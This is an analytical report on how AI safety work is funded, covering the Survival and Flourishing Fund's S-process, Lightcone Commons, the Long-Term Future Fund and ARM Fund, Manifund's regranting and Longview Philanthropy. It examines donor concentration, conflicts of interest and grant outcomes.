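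The published breakdown is somewhat reassuring about the institute. The main panel, which included Soares and Bourgon, recommended only $46,000 for it, and almost all the rest came from three people on another panel. But even when a recommender can't vote on her own employer, the people who do vote may still be her friends, and may need her support for their own projects next year. Outsiders can't check every case, because three of the twelve recommenders chose to stay anonymous, though anonymity also lets a recommender turn down a colleague's project without fear of retaliation.

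#### How much still depends on Tallinn

Tallinn helps to choose the recommenders, decides how much influence each has and can overrule them all. He or one of the fund's advisers picks the speculators, who take his published priorities into account. Those priorities include legal limits on AI, such as liability laws, off-switches and certification for data centres. Someone who opposed all such limits would probably find few supporters on the panels.

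His preferences may also help explain why the 2025 panels directed such different amounts. The three freedom recommenders directed $14 million, more than three times the top of the fund's estimate and almost as much as the main panel's six. The three fairness recommenders directed $1.8 million, less than the fund had expected. The fund did not explain the difference, and warned that recommenders had often looked beyond their own themes.

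Habryka describes Tallinn's giving as intellectually very diverse. He says Tallinn recruits people who disagree with one another and gives them a lot of freedom, and that past grants have supported a campaign for the legal rights of rivers, longevity research and a group that wants people to have more children. This is a fair reply to the criticism that the fund only repeats Tallinn's views, but all the evaluators still depend on his money.

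The fund's designers built the S-process for several donors. The first round of 2021 had two, Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1-process recommendations announcement* (2021), and the second had three. By 2025 Tallinn was the only one. The fund has since tried to interest other donors by publishing *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which gives its evaluators' advice on what to support after Tallinn's money runs out. Donors can use this list without joining a round, but they have no say in who the evaluators are.

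### Lightcone Commons

In the summer of 2026 Habryka launched a platform that opens the same method to any donor who gives away at least $100,000 a year. He expected its first round to distribute $15–25 million and hoped to repeat it every three months. In Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), he listed the tentative funders:

| Funder | First round |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others give $10 million |
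| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5 million |
| Anonymous donor | at least $3 million |
| Another anonymous donor | at least $2 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2 million |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | about $2 million |
| Two smaller donors | about $300,000 together |

(The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund are pooled funds that concentrate on AI.)

Donors can rank projects, evaluators or a mixture of the two. When two donors want to fund the same project, they share its cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one donor has $10 million and wants a project to receive up to $100,000, while another has $5 million and wants it to receive up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so the larger donor pays about $67,000 and the smaller one about $33,000. The smaller donor then pays the last $50,000 alone. Neither donor has to wait for the other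 to give first or pay for more of the project than she wants.

No donor can block another's grant. Until the round ends, donors can also change their budgets or leave, so neither applicants nor other donors can count on the money. Donors then lock in their decisions and have two months to pay. Habryka promises to ban anyone who doesn't pay.

The platform is meant to fix some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's problems. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their fields, and applicants don't need a speculation grant first. Habryka estimates that a donor who brings a trusted evaluator could decide in two or three hours. He suggests about ten hours for a donor who has to choose among the platform's evaluators, and 50 for one who wants to pick the projects herself.

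Donors pay 3 percent to the platform and 2 percent to the evaluators whose advice they follow, with discounts for the largest donors. An evaluator who directed $5 million at the full rate would earn $100,000. This fee could attract better people than an appeal to public spirit would, but it depends on how much money they direct, not on how the grants turn out. Donors will have to judge the results themselves and move their money if an evaluator does badly.

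So far the platform has diversified the sources of money more than the sources of advice. Of the seven evaluators Habryka named for the first round, four were already speculators for Tallinn's fund: Mowshowitz, Soares, Habryka himself and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A fifth, Caleb Parikh, runs both pooled funds on the list of donors. Donors may bring their own evaluators, so this could change as more donors join.

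Despite the number of donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz would also supply more than 60 percent of the money if everyone gave the amounts in the table. But Moskovitz would give through a platform run by Lightcone, an organisation that Good Ventures had stopped funding, and other donors would not need his consent to support projects he refused. Habryka planned to announce the first recommendations around 23 October 2026. If the round goes well, Moskovitz intends to give $10 million over the platform's first year.

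## The Long-Term Future Fund: separating a public fund from its largest backer

The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the pooled funds that joined the first round of Lightcone Commons, was closing down at the time. It had accepted donations of any size since 2017 and granted them mostly to individuals and small projects, increasingly in AI safety. On 11 August 2026 its managers announced that they were stepping back. They planned to put roughly $2 million, more than half of what the fund had left, into Lightcone Commons. Three years earlier they had tried to make the fund independent of Open Philanthropy, its largest backer.

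### How the fund chose grants

The Centre for Effective Altruism set up the fund as part of EA Funds, which also has funds for animal welfare, global health and the effective altruism movement itself (the EA Infrastructure Fund). About five managers chose the grants. Most worked on the fund part-time while running organisations or doing research, which the fund thought made them better judges than full-time grantmakers. Anyone could apply at any time, and most grants were between $5,000 and $200,000.

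One manager investigated each application, and disputed cases went to a vote. In one disputed case, the fund gave $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for newcomers to AI safety. The investigating manager strongly supported the grant, but two others who studied it in detail were unconvinced. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, explained that the fund leaned towards making a grant when one manager was very excited and the rest were more neutral. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a similar preference.

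### Work that larger funders missed

Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants usually ranged from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars to the low millions, which left out researchers who needed, for example, $40,000 to work for six months. In 2023 it also had no open application for technical safety research and only one person working full-time on such grants. One of its grantmakers estimated that only about 10 percent of the Long-Term Future Fund's better applicants also applied to Open Philanthropy (Zhang, 2023, *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*).

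The fund made grants as small as the $1,500 it gave Joshua Clymer to rent computer chips for his first technical safety project, which led to a published paper. It was also the first significant funder of Robert Miles, whose YouTube videos about AI risk typically get 100,000 to 200,000 views. It gave an early $316,000 to MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors and later became one of the field's established training programmes. By late 2024, according to *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, more than two thirds of the trainees in a typical MATS cohort were applying to the fund for money to continue their research.

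The fund supported independent researchers who used sparse autoencoders, a method for finding interpretable features inside a language model. Zhang thought this work and similar research at Anthropic were among the most meaningful advances of 2023. A senior figure in technical safety objected that Anthropic's version was much more valuable, because only it gave other researchers enough evidence to build on. Zhang admitted he lacked the expertise to judge who was right.

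### The 2023 separation

Open Philanthropy provided 40 percent of the fund's money in 2022 and paid all of EA Funds' operating costs, about $700,000 a year. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund from February 2021, took a job at Open Philanthropy that April. Her supervisor there, Claire Zabel, regularly advised Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, and sat on the board of the charity that housed it.

After FTX failed, Open Philanthropy's staff approached Parikh with steps to make EA Funds visibly independent. In *EA Funds organisational update*, Parikh (2023) hoped that small projects would rely less on one funder and feel freer to disagree with it. He wanted EA Funds to be able to pursue ideas that Open Philanthropy found less promising. Zabel wrote in the same post that Open Philanthropy wanted other grantmakers to guard against its blind spots. Both organisations also wanted to reduce the risk that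 one would damage the other's reputation.

A reader asked how the change would bring in more diverse perspectives. Parikh first answered that EA Funds had no explicit plans for that, though he expected it to make some decisions differently. When the reader called the announcement a little misleading, Parikh accepted the point and withdrew his remark about having no plans.

Bergal agreed to step down as chair, and so did her counterpart at the EA Infrastructure Fund, who also worked at Open Philanthropy. Parikh would report to a different board member. But the new rules were loose. EA Funds was "unlikely" to let anyone chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy, and ordinary fund managers could still do both jobs.

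### What one outside dollar unlocked

Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grants with a matching offer. For six months from August 2023, it would give the Long-Term Future Fund $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. It offered the EA Infrastructure Fund the same terms. It would not match gifts from anyone who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year in total, or who appeared to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field, which probably ruled out Jaan Tallinn. Zabel did not want the funds to go from depending on one major donor to depending on another.

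A gift of $100 therefore brought the fund $300. Once outside donors had given $1.75 million, Open Philanthropy would reach its matching limit and the fund would have $5.25 million. Later gifts would not be matched.

The managers thought they could spend $1 million a month well, or $6 million over the six months. Parikh expected the public to give about $720,000 without a special appeal, which the match would raise to $2.16 million, leaving a gap of $3.84 million. He calculated that another $1.27 million in donations would close it, but he overlooked the $3.5 million cap on the match. Total donations would have been about $2 million, and Open Philanthropy would have had to add $4 million. Linch Zhang (2023), one of the managers, corrected the target in an appeal that added $200,000 for operating costs and asked the public for $2.7 million. With the full $3.5 million match, that would make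 $6.2 million.

By 13 September the fund had raised about $1.1 million, including firm promises, and by 21 December donors had used up the match. By then the EA Infrastructure Fund had claimed only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million match, and EA Funds did not expect it to claim the full amount.

The attempt at independence temporarily made the fund more reliant on Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy had supplied 40 percent of the fund's money in 2022, but under the match it gave two dollars for every dollar from the public, or two thirds of the combined amount. Even if the public had given the full $2.7 million, Open Philanthropy's share would have been 56 percent. However, outside donors gained more influence over how much the fund received. Previously, an extra dollar from the public could lead Open Philanthropy to give the fund a dollar less and spend it elsewhere, whereas each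 matched dollar brought in two more from Open Philanthropy.

Zabel said the matching money would probably have gone to other grantmaking projects in Open Philanthropy's longtermist portfolio. The match therefore mainly changed who spent the money. It increased the field's total funding only to the extent that it attracted gifts people would not otherwise have made.

The end of the match also left a large funding gap. Donations of $1.75 million over six months, just enough to use up the match, supported spending of $875,000 a month with it but could support only about $292,000 a month without it. Open Philanthropy recorded two further grants to EA Funds, totalling $5.03 million, for operating expenses and for both funds to regrant. This is close to what the two matches would have cost. If the grants did cover the matches, Open Philanthropy was still paying some of the operating costs after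 the separation.

### Less money and slow answers

The fund's payout reports cover irregular periods. The first row below comes from the April 2023 report (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and the second from the 2024 report.

| Period | Grants paid | Total paid | Average per month | Applications accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.16 million | $760,000 | 37 percent |
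| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $5.36 million | $488,000 | 19 percent |

The separation explains only part of the fall. The managers had already raised their standard at the end of 2022, when money became scarce across the field, and they raised it several more times as the fund's own cash ran low, until the standard peaked around September 2023. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager, had wanted to fund a third to a half of the AI safety applications in one batch, but the fund was on course to pay for far fewer. After the appeal, the managers were able to lower the standard to about its early 2023 level.

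Applicants also waited longer than the fund had led them to expect. On its website, the fund promised an answer within eight weeks and typically within four. The median wait was 29 days in the period to April 2023. That September, Zhang put the median at about a month and the average at about two months, so some people must have waited far longer than the median. Lack of money lengthened the delays, because managers held on to good applications while they waited for donations or looked for another funder.

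One critic argued that if the fund couldn't manage the basics, people who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy should look elsewhere. Zhang called this "very fair". Parikh disagreed, since he had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Another defender of the fund pointed out that applications had increased about fivefold in a year or two. The managers handled around 250 grants a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff. Zhang also thought some of the fund's problems came from having a chair who was unsure whether its work mattered more than her job at Open Philanthropy.

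JJ Hepburn, who ran AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field, wrote that his experience as an applicant to EA Funds was a significant part of his decision to close the group. Parikh apologised and asked him for feedback. In *Uncommon career advice*, Hepburn argued that publishing average response times made things worse, because an applicant still waiting five days past the average couldn't tell whether to send a reminder.

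### The AI Risk Mitigation Fund

The managers hoped to reach donors who worried about AI but had no interest in effective altruism or longtermism. On 27 December 2023 they quietly launched the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, or ARM Fund, in time for Americans to deduct gifts from that year's taxes. ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* argued that AI companies have a financial reason to favour some kinds of safety research over others, and that researchers outside the companies can criticise them more freely. The fund was less strict about its distance from Open Philanthropy, which had staff on its advisory board, according to its *Introducing the AI Risk Mitigation Fund* (2023).

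The new fund began with roughly the same managers as the old one and expected many of the same applicants. If both funds would have paid for a project, a gift to the ARM Fund freed money in the Long-Term Future Fund for something else, possibly biosecurity. A donor who wanted to support only AI safety could therefore be indirectly paying for other work, though the ARM Fund told donors about this effect.

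It is unclear how much the ARM Fund has raised. In March 2026 its *Grants* page still listed only awards its team had recommended for the Long-Term Future Fund, with a promise to announce its own grants soon. Its *AI Risk Mitigation Fund* page on a public donation site showed a handful of donors and a birthday fundraiser that had brought in $120. Yet the fund planned to put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Most of that probably came from larger donors who gave privately.

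### Closure

The 2024 payout report mentioned plans to look for institutional funders and larger individual donors. By mid-2026 the fund had gone a long time without publishing another payout report, and outsiders could only guess that it was spending about $3 million a year. It was also in a transition that delayed some grants.

The fund closed for reasons other than money. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds*, Parikh (2026) wrote that other funders had taken up much of its work and that its managers had more valuable things to do. The fund had gained more freedom from its largest donor, but it was still constrained by the Centre for Effective Altruism, which again housed EA Funds. Grants to individuals, companies and projects close to political advocacy created legal risks for the centre, and Parikh found himself limiting the grants he would consider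 to those it could easily handle.

About $3.7 million remained, and the managers kept control of roughly $2.8 million of it for existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons. Habryka was also one of the fund's managers, so Lightcone waived its fees on the money. A commenter replied that fees were the smaller problem, because the field is so small that many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

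The other $0.9 million went to start the Transformative AI Fund, a successor within EA Funds with a new, full-time team led by Lowe Lundin. According to EA Funds, the old fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in its lifetime. About half of that money went out in the 27 months the table covers.

### Can small donors carry such a fund?

In mid-2023 the public was giving about $120,000 a month without a special appeal, or $1.44 million a year. Zhang counted $400,000 a year as the fund's fair share of operating costs, which would leave about $1 million for grants. That is enough to pay ten people $100,000 each for a year, which *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* treats as roughly the minimum such a fund needs to do its job. The managers thought they could spend about twelve times that amount well in 2023.

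During the appeal, donors contributed at least $1.75 million in about four months, nearly four times the usual rate, but Open Philanthropy was tripling the value of each gift at the time. The fund does not seem to have published how much of this came from small donors, and its managers had offered to speak personally with anyone considering a gift of more than $30,000.

Small donors can also cut back at the same time. EA Funds blamed its fall in donations partly on the poor performance of technology shares and cryptocurrency, which also hurt the field's largest donors in 2022.

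They also have to take a good deal on trust. In the year to March 2024, about a quarter of the money the fund paid out went to recipients who had asked for anonymity or for no public report. The Transformative AI Fund's team argues that most individuals will still do better giving through a fund, because someone giving alone mainly hears about well-known organisations, which are the least likely to need the money. It plans to publish quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026. Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, lists the new fund on its *Effective Altruism Funds* page but has not evaluated it and so does not yet recommend it.

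## Manifund: giving individuals budgets to grant

Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in early 2023, divides donors' money into separate budgets and lets one person decide how to grant each one, whereas a committee chose the Long-Term Future Fund's grants. Chen had earlier founded Manifold Markets, a forecasting site where people bet play money on future events. Manifold's first investment round began with an offer from one of the FTX Future Fund's regrantors. Manifund copied the FTX Future Fund's regranting programme on a far smaller scale and made almost all of it public.

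### From proposal to payment

Anyone can post a proposal on Manifund's site, where donors and regrantors can discuss or fund it. Regrantors also approach people who haven't applied. When a regrantor decides to make a grant, she publishes the amount and her reasons. Manifund's staff then check that the project is genuine, legal and fits the purposes of the charity behind the site. The charity has 501(c)(3) status under US tax law, which bars it from giving to political campaigns.

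At the 2023 launch, Manifund expected most grants to take less than two weeks. By 2025 it could deliver money to a recipient's bank account within a week of the recommendation. It also handles the grant agreements and transfers. Most donor-advised funds give only to established charities, but Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* points out that people who hold such funds can use the platform to support an individual researcher or a company.

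Manifund is proudest of its August 2023 grant to Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues, who wanted six months to test developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who had mentored Hoogland, gave $100,000 and explained on the site why he thought the team could do the work. Three other regrantors brought the total to $143,200. Hoogland later said that the funding let the team start months earlier than it otherwise would have, and that the public endorsements had probably helped it raise more.

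That October the team launched a research organisation, Timaeus, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $455,000 the same autumn. Timaeus and its collaborators later published many papers. In June 2026 Timaeus announced it was merging into Resolution, a new organisation whose other founders came mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving gave Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far.

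### How much the regrantors control

An anonymous donor paid for most of the first year and chose five well-known regrantors, who received up to $400,000 each. In its review of 2023, Manifund reported that it had added 11 regrantors with about $50,000 each, funded mainly by a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The later figures come from Manifund (2025), its *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) and its dashboard, *Where regrantors give*.

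| Cycle | Regranting budget | Regrantors | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.8 million | 16 | Anonymous donor ($1.4 million); Manifund's own funds ($400,000) |
| 2024 | About $1.2 million spent | Unclear | Unclear |
| 2025 | $2.1 million | 13 | Donors it did not name |
| 2026 | $2–5 million sought | 10–35 | Outside donors, and regrantors who pay for their own budgets |

The 2024 figure is an estimate, equal to the $5.1 million on the dashboard minus the regrants made in 2023 and in the 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026.

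Much more money passes through the platform than the regrantors control. Manifund handled about $6 million in 234 grants in 2025 and about $3 million in the first half of 2026. The regrants on its dashboard total about $1.1 million for April to December 2025 and $840,000 for January to June 2026.

For much of the rest, Manifund provides the legal and payment services while someone else chooses the recipients. The blogger Scott Alexander and his judges picked 33 projects for $1.35 million in the 2024 round of his ACX Grants, and Manifund (2024) paid them. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has used the platform for loans and investments, including $400,000 for the company Equistamp, so adding that fund's total to Manifund's counts some money twice. Members of the public can also fund projects directly, and about 40 of them gave $95,000 in 2023.

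### Why individuals might find better projects

Manifund argues that specialists hear about promising people before a foundation does, and can offer them money without waiting for an application or persuading a committee. It asks these regrantors to look for grants that are "local, small & fast" and to leave established organisations to larger funders. Regrantors who choose well can get bigger budgets.

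Hubinger's grant to Hoogland fits this account closely. Other regrantors relied less on private knowledge. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Joel Becker wrote that he had expected his wide professional network to be his main advantage. Of his eight grants in 2023, only one came from asking his contacts for recommendations, and only one from something he would have known anyway. He suspected that part of a $50,000 budget was too little to fund the best ideas his contacts might suggest, such as a new organisation and someone to run it. He did, however, prompt three people to ask for money who otherwise might not have.

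The best-known regrantors were often too busy to look for projects. Manifund found that the five with the largest budgets made fewer grants than the others, apart from Hubinger, who made nine. Much of their money was still unspent a couple of weeks before the end of 2023. Then three of them recommended so many grants that Manifund ran short and had to refuse two it would normally have approved. Manifund could pay within days, but its regrantors had a December deadline and little reason to act before it.

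Regrantors showed some variety of judgement in the 2025 cycle. About half of the 146 grants were for $5,000 or less. Two regrantors together gave $100,000 for a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI, and four gave Lightcone $135,000, two of them noting that it struggled to get money from the usual funders. But the largest recipient was Forethought, a research group that is hard to call a small local discovery. It received $365,000 from five regrantors, nearly a fifth of the total.

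Publishing every decision also makes the decisions less independent. Manifund says that two of the regrantors who supported Timaeus did so because of Hubinger's money and endorsement. Following another regrantor in this way helps a good project raise money quickly, but it means that the four grants to Timaeus were not separate judgements.

### Early grants that grew

Several small grants went to people who later attracted much larger funders:

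- Robert Long received $7,200 from Becker for five weeks of research on AI consciousness, when he had been unsure whether to ask for money. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and assessed the welfare of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.
- Neuronpedia received its first funding, $2,500, and became a tool that researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic use to study the inside of models.
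- ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, was a part-time operation on $35,000 a year when two regrantors gave it about $38,000. It now has five full-time staff.

Long's case matters most for donor diversification because Good Ventures withdrew from funding research on digital minds the following year. In contrast, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had already raised $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund when regrantors gave it $335,000.

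Manifund has tried to put a number on its success with Timaeus. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the organisation as if it were a startup:

1. Timaeus raised about $600,000 in 2023.
2. Manifund credits it with 20 percent of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million.
3. That is 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023.
4. The regrantors' $143,000 would therefore be worth about $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting by then.

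The result depends heavily on the 20 percent, which is a guess. If Timaeus deserved less than about 14 percent of the credit, the grant would no longer cover the cost of the programme. Even with the correct share, the result would measure how much Coefficient Giving was willing to pay, not what the research achieved. Jesse Richardson of Manifund thought Timaeus would probably have found its later funding anyway. If so, the regrants mainly gave Timaeus a few extra months, which may still be valuable in a fast-moving field.

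Manifund also compiled the list of successes itself, to raise money. Its staff had an AI model rank past grants, then featured six that ranked near the top. They have not published a similar account of what happened to the rest of the 201 projects, so nobody can work out a success rate.

### Grants that Manifund had doubts about

Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, criticised three large grants:

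- Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of the FTX Future Fund, gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research organisation, for a new test of advanced models. The details were confidential. Epoch already had large funders, and Richardson worried that such tests help companies to train more capable systems.
- Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 to a publishing platform that the centre was setting up.
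- Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French policy group that Richardson thought might be growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders.

Chen added that all three groups might deserve the money, but he objected that they were already well known, whereas a regrantor should act like an early investor. Hendrycks disputed his inclusion because the platform had been open for only a couple of weeks.

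Gleave's defence of the SaferAI grant was stronger. He said the group was one of very few to have gained any traction in European policy and couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money. For a donor who wants to support work the largest funder can't, SaferAI is a better choice than a new project that Open Philanthropy would soon fund, though a donor who mainly wants to discover new talent may reasonably pass it over.

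None of the three had clearly failed when Richardson wrote his review. He was judging whether they suited the programme, so it is little evidence of how often regrants achieve nothing.

### Friends, employers and mentors

Regranting's main advantage is local knowledge, but that knowledge usually comes from personal relationships, which are also a source of bias. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland, so he knew how good Hoogland was, but he may also have wanted him to succeed. Many of the 2025 regrantors had themselves received Manifund grants in earlier years.

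At the start, two of Manifund's own staff had budgets of $50,000 each: Chen and Rachel Weinberg, the programmer who built the site. The two had just married. A commenter on the launch post asked whether giving this power to someone with no grantmaking experience was close to corruption. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad and said she had been uncomfortable about it. Chen replied that they had told their main donor, and that they needed to use the site themselves to improve it. Another commenter thought $10,000 would have been enough for that.

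Manifund also lent $300,000 to a trading firm owned by Marcus Abramovitch, one of its regrantors. Manifund later reported a good return on the loan, but a charity invites suspicion when it lends to its own decision-makers, even if they repay.

Manifund guards against conflicts of interest mainly by making grants public, so donors can see who gave what to whom. Some regrantors also declare their connections or leave a grant to a colleague. Becker recommended one biosecurity project to another regrantor and did not fund it himself because he had a conflict of interest. But Manifund has no general ban on regrantors funding projects they are involved in. After the Hendrycks grant, Richardson suggested only that they be more sceptical about doing so.

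Publicity can't help people whom no regrantor knows. Commenters noticed in 2023 that the first regrantors were concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area and that none were from Africa. Manifund's founders accepted the criticism and asked for suggestions, and by 2025 they listed geographic coverage among their criteria. Open proposals help outsiders a little, but regrantors generally prefer projects they have started themselves. Nobody has to answer applicants, who may wait for a decision when no one is considering their proposal.

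### One person's opinion

Manifund checks that a grant is lawful and leaves the regrantor to judge whether it's wise. One commenter, who knew both the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX programme, said he made better grants when working with a team. He proposed a full-time investigator to gather information for all the regrantors. Chen answered that consultation would slow down grants below about $20,000, though he thought a vote made sense above some threshold, perhaps $100,000. In 2025 regrantors could still make grants alone.

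This approach is sensible for a $2,500 website but riskier for a project like Epoch's, where the unilateralist's curse applies. Public comments may expose a mistake, but commenters have little information about confidential proposals.

In its latest appeal, Manifund replies that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. Becker partly agrees, but he argues that early grants look unusually strong because regrantors start with the few excellent projects they already know. Manifund could therefore be disappointed if it gave the same people more money.

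### Many decisions, few donors

Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application* (2023) reports that Manifund had raised about $2.4 million by September 2023, with $1.5 million from an anonymous donor, $500,000 from the FTX Future Fund and $400,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If the anonymous donor had left, the regrantors would have lost most of their funding, however much their views differed.

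Manifund asked Open Philanthropy for $5 million, half of the budget it hoped to raise for the next year, but did not get it. It had also hoped that good grants would persuade the public to add to regrantors' budgets, but individual donors much preferred to fund specific projects. Becker saw only one person give to a regrantor. By the end of 2023, Manifund admitted that it had made little progress in attracting technology founders and traders.

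Manifund's 2026 plan invites people with at least $50,000 to fund their own grant budgets, and asks employees of AI companies to cover part of theirs. Manifund tested the idea with Leo Gao, who had made ten grants of $10,000, according to *Find funding fast*. This could bring in new money. But someone who spends her own money through Manifund is an ordinary donor with help with the paperwork, and many wealthy people have neither the time nor the knowledge to choose grants themselves.

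Regranting also does little to replace the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, because regrantors can help a project start but can't pay for it once it has grown. Timaeus and ChinaTalk both went on to take money from Coefficient Giving.

### Other fast grants

Three similar programmes opened in the same year as Manifund. Lightcone's Lightspeed Grants was the largest, but it seems to have stopped after 2023. The Nonlinear Network let applicants send one form to many funders and drew about 500 applications. It had no large budget of its own, and Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* describes inviting some of the network's best applicants to apply to Manifund as well. The network also seems to be inactive. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports ambitious science, opened a fund for AI safety that appears to have lasted longer.

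BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work in AI safety, joined them in 2026 with quick grants for individuals and new projects. It had given about $400,000 and planned to raise that to about $4 million for the year, which would be more than Manifund's regrantors have ever given in one cycle.

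## Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund: advising wealthy donors

Donor advisers try to turn wealthy people who may know little about AI safety into regular funders, whereas regranting programmes need donors who have already decided to fund it. The best-known adviser in the field is Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in London in 2018. It works on AI, nuclear weapons and biosecurity, and does not charge donors. It had 24 staff in late 2025 and planned to have at least 35 by the end of 2026.

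### From first meeting to regular giving

Wealthy donors may meet Longview's staff through another donor or at its invitation-only gatherings for philanthropists and experts. Longview then introduces them to specialists and briefs them on the risks. It also runs courses and residential summits and helps donors plan their giving, according to the profile *Longview Philanthropy*. It may introduce them to the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very wealthy people to give away most of their fortunes. Three of its donors have signed after such an introduction, according to Longview Philanthropy's *About*.

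Longview's grantmakers look for projects the donor could support. They start with a long list of suggestions from their own researchers and outside experts. For the most promising, they ask what would happen without the grant, how capable the key people are, and how the project could fail or do harm. In a second stage, they settle the remaining questions and the budget. They recommend a grant only if at least two of them consider it exceptional.

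The donor receives a written report with the main evidence for the grant, the best case against it and some numerical predictions of what it will achieve. If she approves, staff check how the recipient is governed, whether it is properly registered and whether it expects any major changes. She can pay from her own foundation or a donor-advised fund. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes how staff afterwards check in regularly with the recipient and ask themselves whether they would make the same grant again. They investigate again before recommending a renewal. A donor who hears what her first gift achieved and receives the next proposal is more likely to keep giving.

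The main outside review of this process is Michael Townsend's *Evaluation report* (2023), written for Giving What We Can. Townsend saw some of Longview's internal records and was mostly impressed. For one technical grant, staff had consulted two independent experts and made later payments depend on the first year's results. For an older grant, he compared Longview's predictions with public information and found the recipient had done at least as well as Longview expected.

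He also found that Longview made predictions for only some grants and checked them only when considering a renewal, so it learned less from projects it had stopped funding. It had no fixed standard for approving a grant. Staff ranked the available projects informally and funded the best ones. Longview replied that it made few enough grants to compare them directly, and that it would consider changing its approach if the number rose.

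The review had limits. Townsend's team spent only about ten working days on each organisation it assessed, and saw just one project that Longview had studied thoroughly but not funded. Giving What We Can had also started the public fund under review and written the fund's grant reports.

### Three ways to give

| Channel | Who can use it | Who chooses the grants | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
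| Personal advice | Mainly donors giving over $1 million a year | The donor, from Longview's recommendations | Very little |
| Private funds | Mainly donors giving over $100,000 | Longview | General descriptions |
| Emerging Challenges Fund | Anyone, until September 2026 | Longview | Recipients, amounts and reasons |

Only the first channel is strictly donor advice, since the other two are pooled funds. Pooling makes giving much easier for donors who have no time to read reports, but it also means that one team decides where many donors' money goes.

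The main private fund for AI is the Frontier AI Fund. Between December 2024 and September 2025 it raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations, an average of about $617,000 each, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. The money supported research, training, communications and advocacy. Longview later removed the amounts raised and paid out from its public description of the fund, and it offers the full report only to people considering a gift of more than $100,000. Longview says that keeping reports private lets it support riskier, more ambitious or confidential projects. But outsiders can't judge the fund's choices, whereas they can read and dispute a Manifund regrantor's reasons.

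Longview opened a second private fund in 2025 for work on digital sentience, one of the areas that Good Ventures had left the year before. A reader who endorsed the Frontier AI Fund raised a concern about the new fund in the comments below Longview's appeal. He feared it would recruit people to study whether today's systems are conscious, while he thought the most important decisions concerned the far more numerous digital minds that might exist later. The fund's manager answered that hardly any researchers, engineers or lawyers specialised in the subject yet, so broad recruitment had to come first. About half of the recent money had gone to building the field and 40 percent to research. The reader still doubted that anyone could steer the new recruits towards the questions he cared about.

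### The public fund and its "legible" test

Longview and Giving What We Can launched the Emerging Challenges Fund in August 2022 as the Longtermism Fund. In 2025 it received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, an average of about $690 each.

The fund added two tests to Longview's usual ones. A project needed a "legible" case, meaning a public explanation of how it would help that would appeal to many kinds of donor. Longview also asked whether the recipient would benefit from a wide range of supporters. The fund's largest award in 2024, which Longview reported as $733,000 to six European civil society groups for work on the EU's AI Act, fits both tests. A group that lobbies European officials can more easily show its independence from large funders and technology companies if some of its money comes from 2,000 ordinary donors.

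The first test ruled out some work that might have been very good. A security project may have to keep its methods secret. The case for a new line of technical research may make sense only to a few specialists, and the case for an unknown founder may depend on a private reference. Townsend accepted this tradeoff because he wanted a fund that many donors could understand and trust. He advised people who thought the best projects were hard to explain to look elsewhere.

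The test probably affected who paid for projects more than which projects received money. Townsend noted that other funders, such as Open Philanthropy or Longview's own major donors, would often have paid for the same grants. In those cases, as with gifts to the ARM Fund, the grant frees up another funder's money. If a major donor was ready to give a think tank $150,000 and the public fund pays instead, the think tank gains a broader base of support but no extra money, and the donor can spend her $150,000 on a confidential project that the public fund could not have supported.

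In 2026 Longview decided to close the fund and accept donations until 30 September. It explained in *Emerging Challenges Fund* that running a public fund covering several causes took sustained attention, and that it was better at advising major donors. The fund had granted just over $3.5 million in four years, while Longview as a whole directed many times that amount in 2025 alone.

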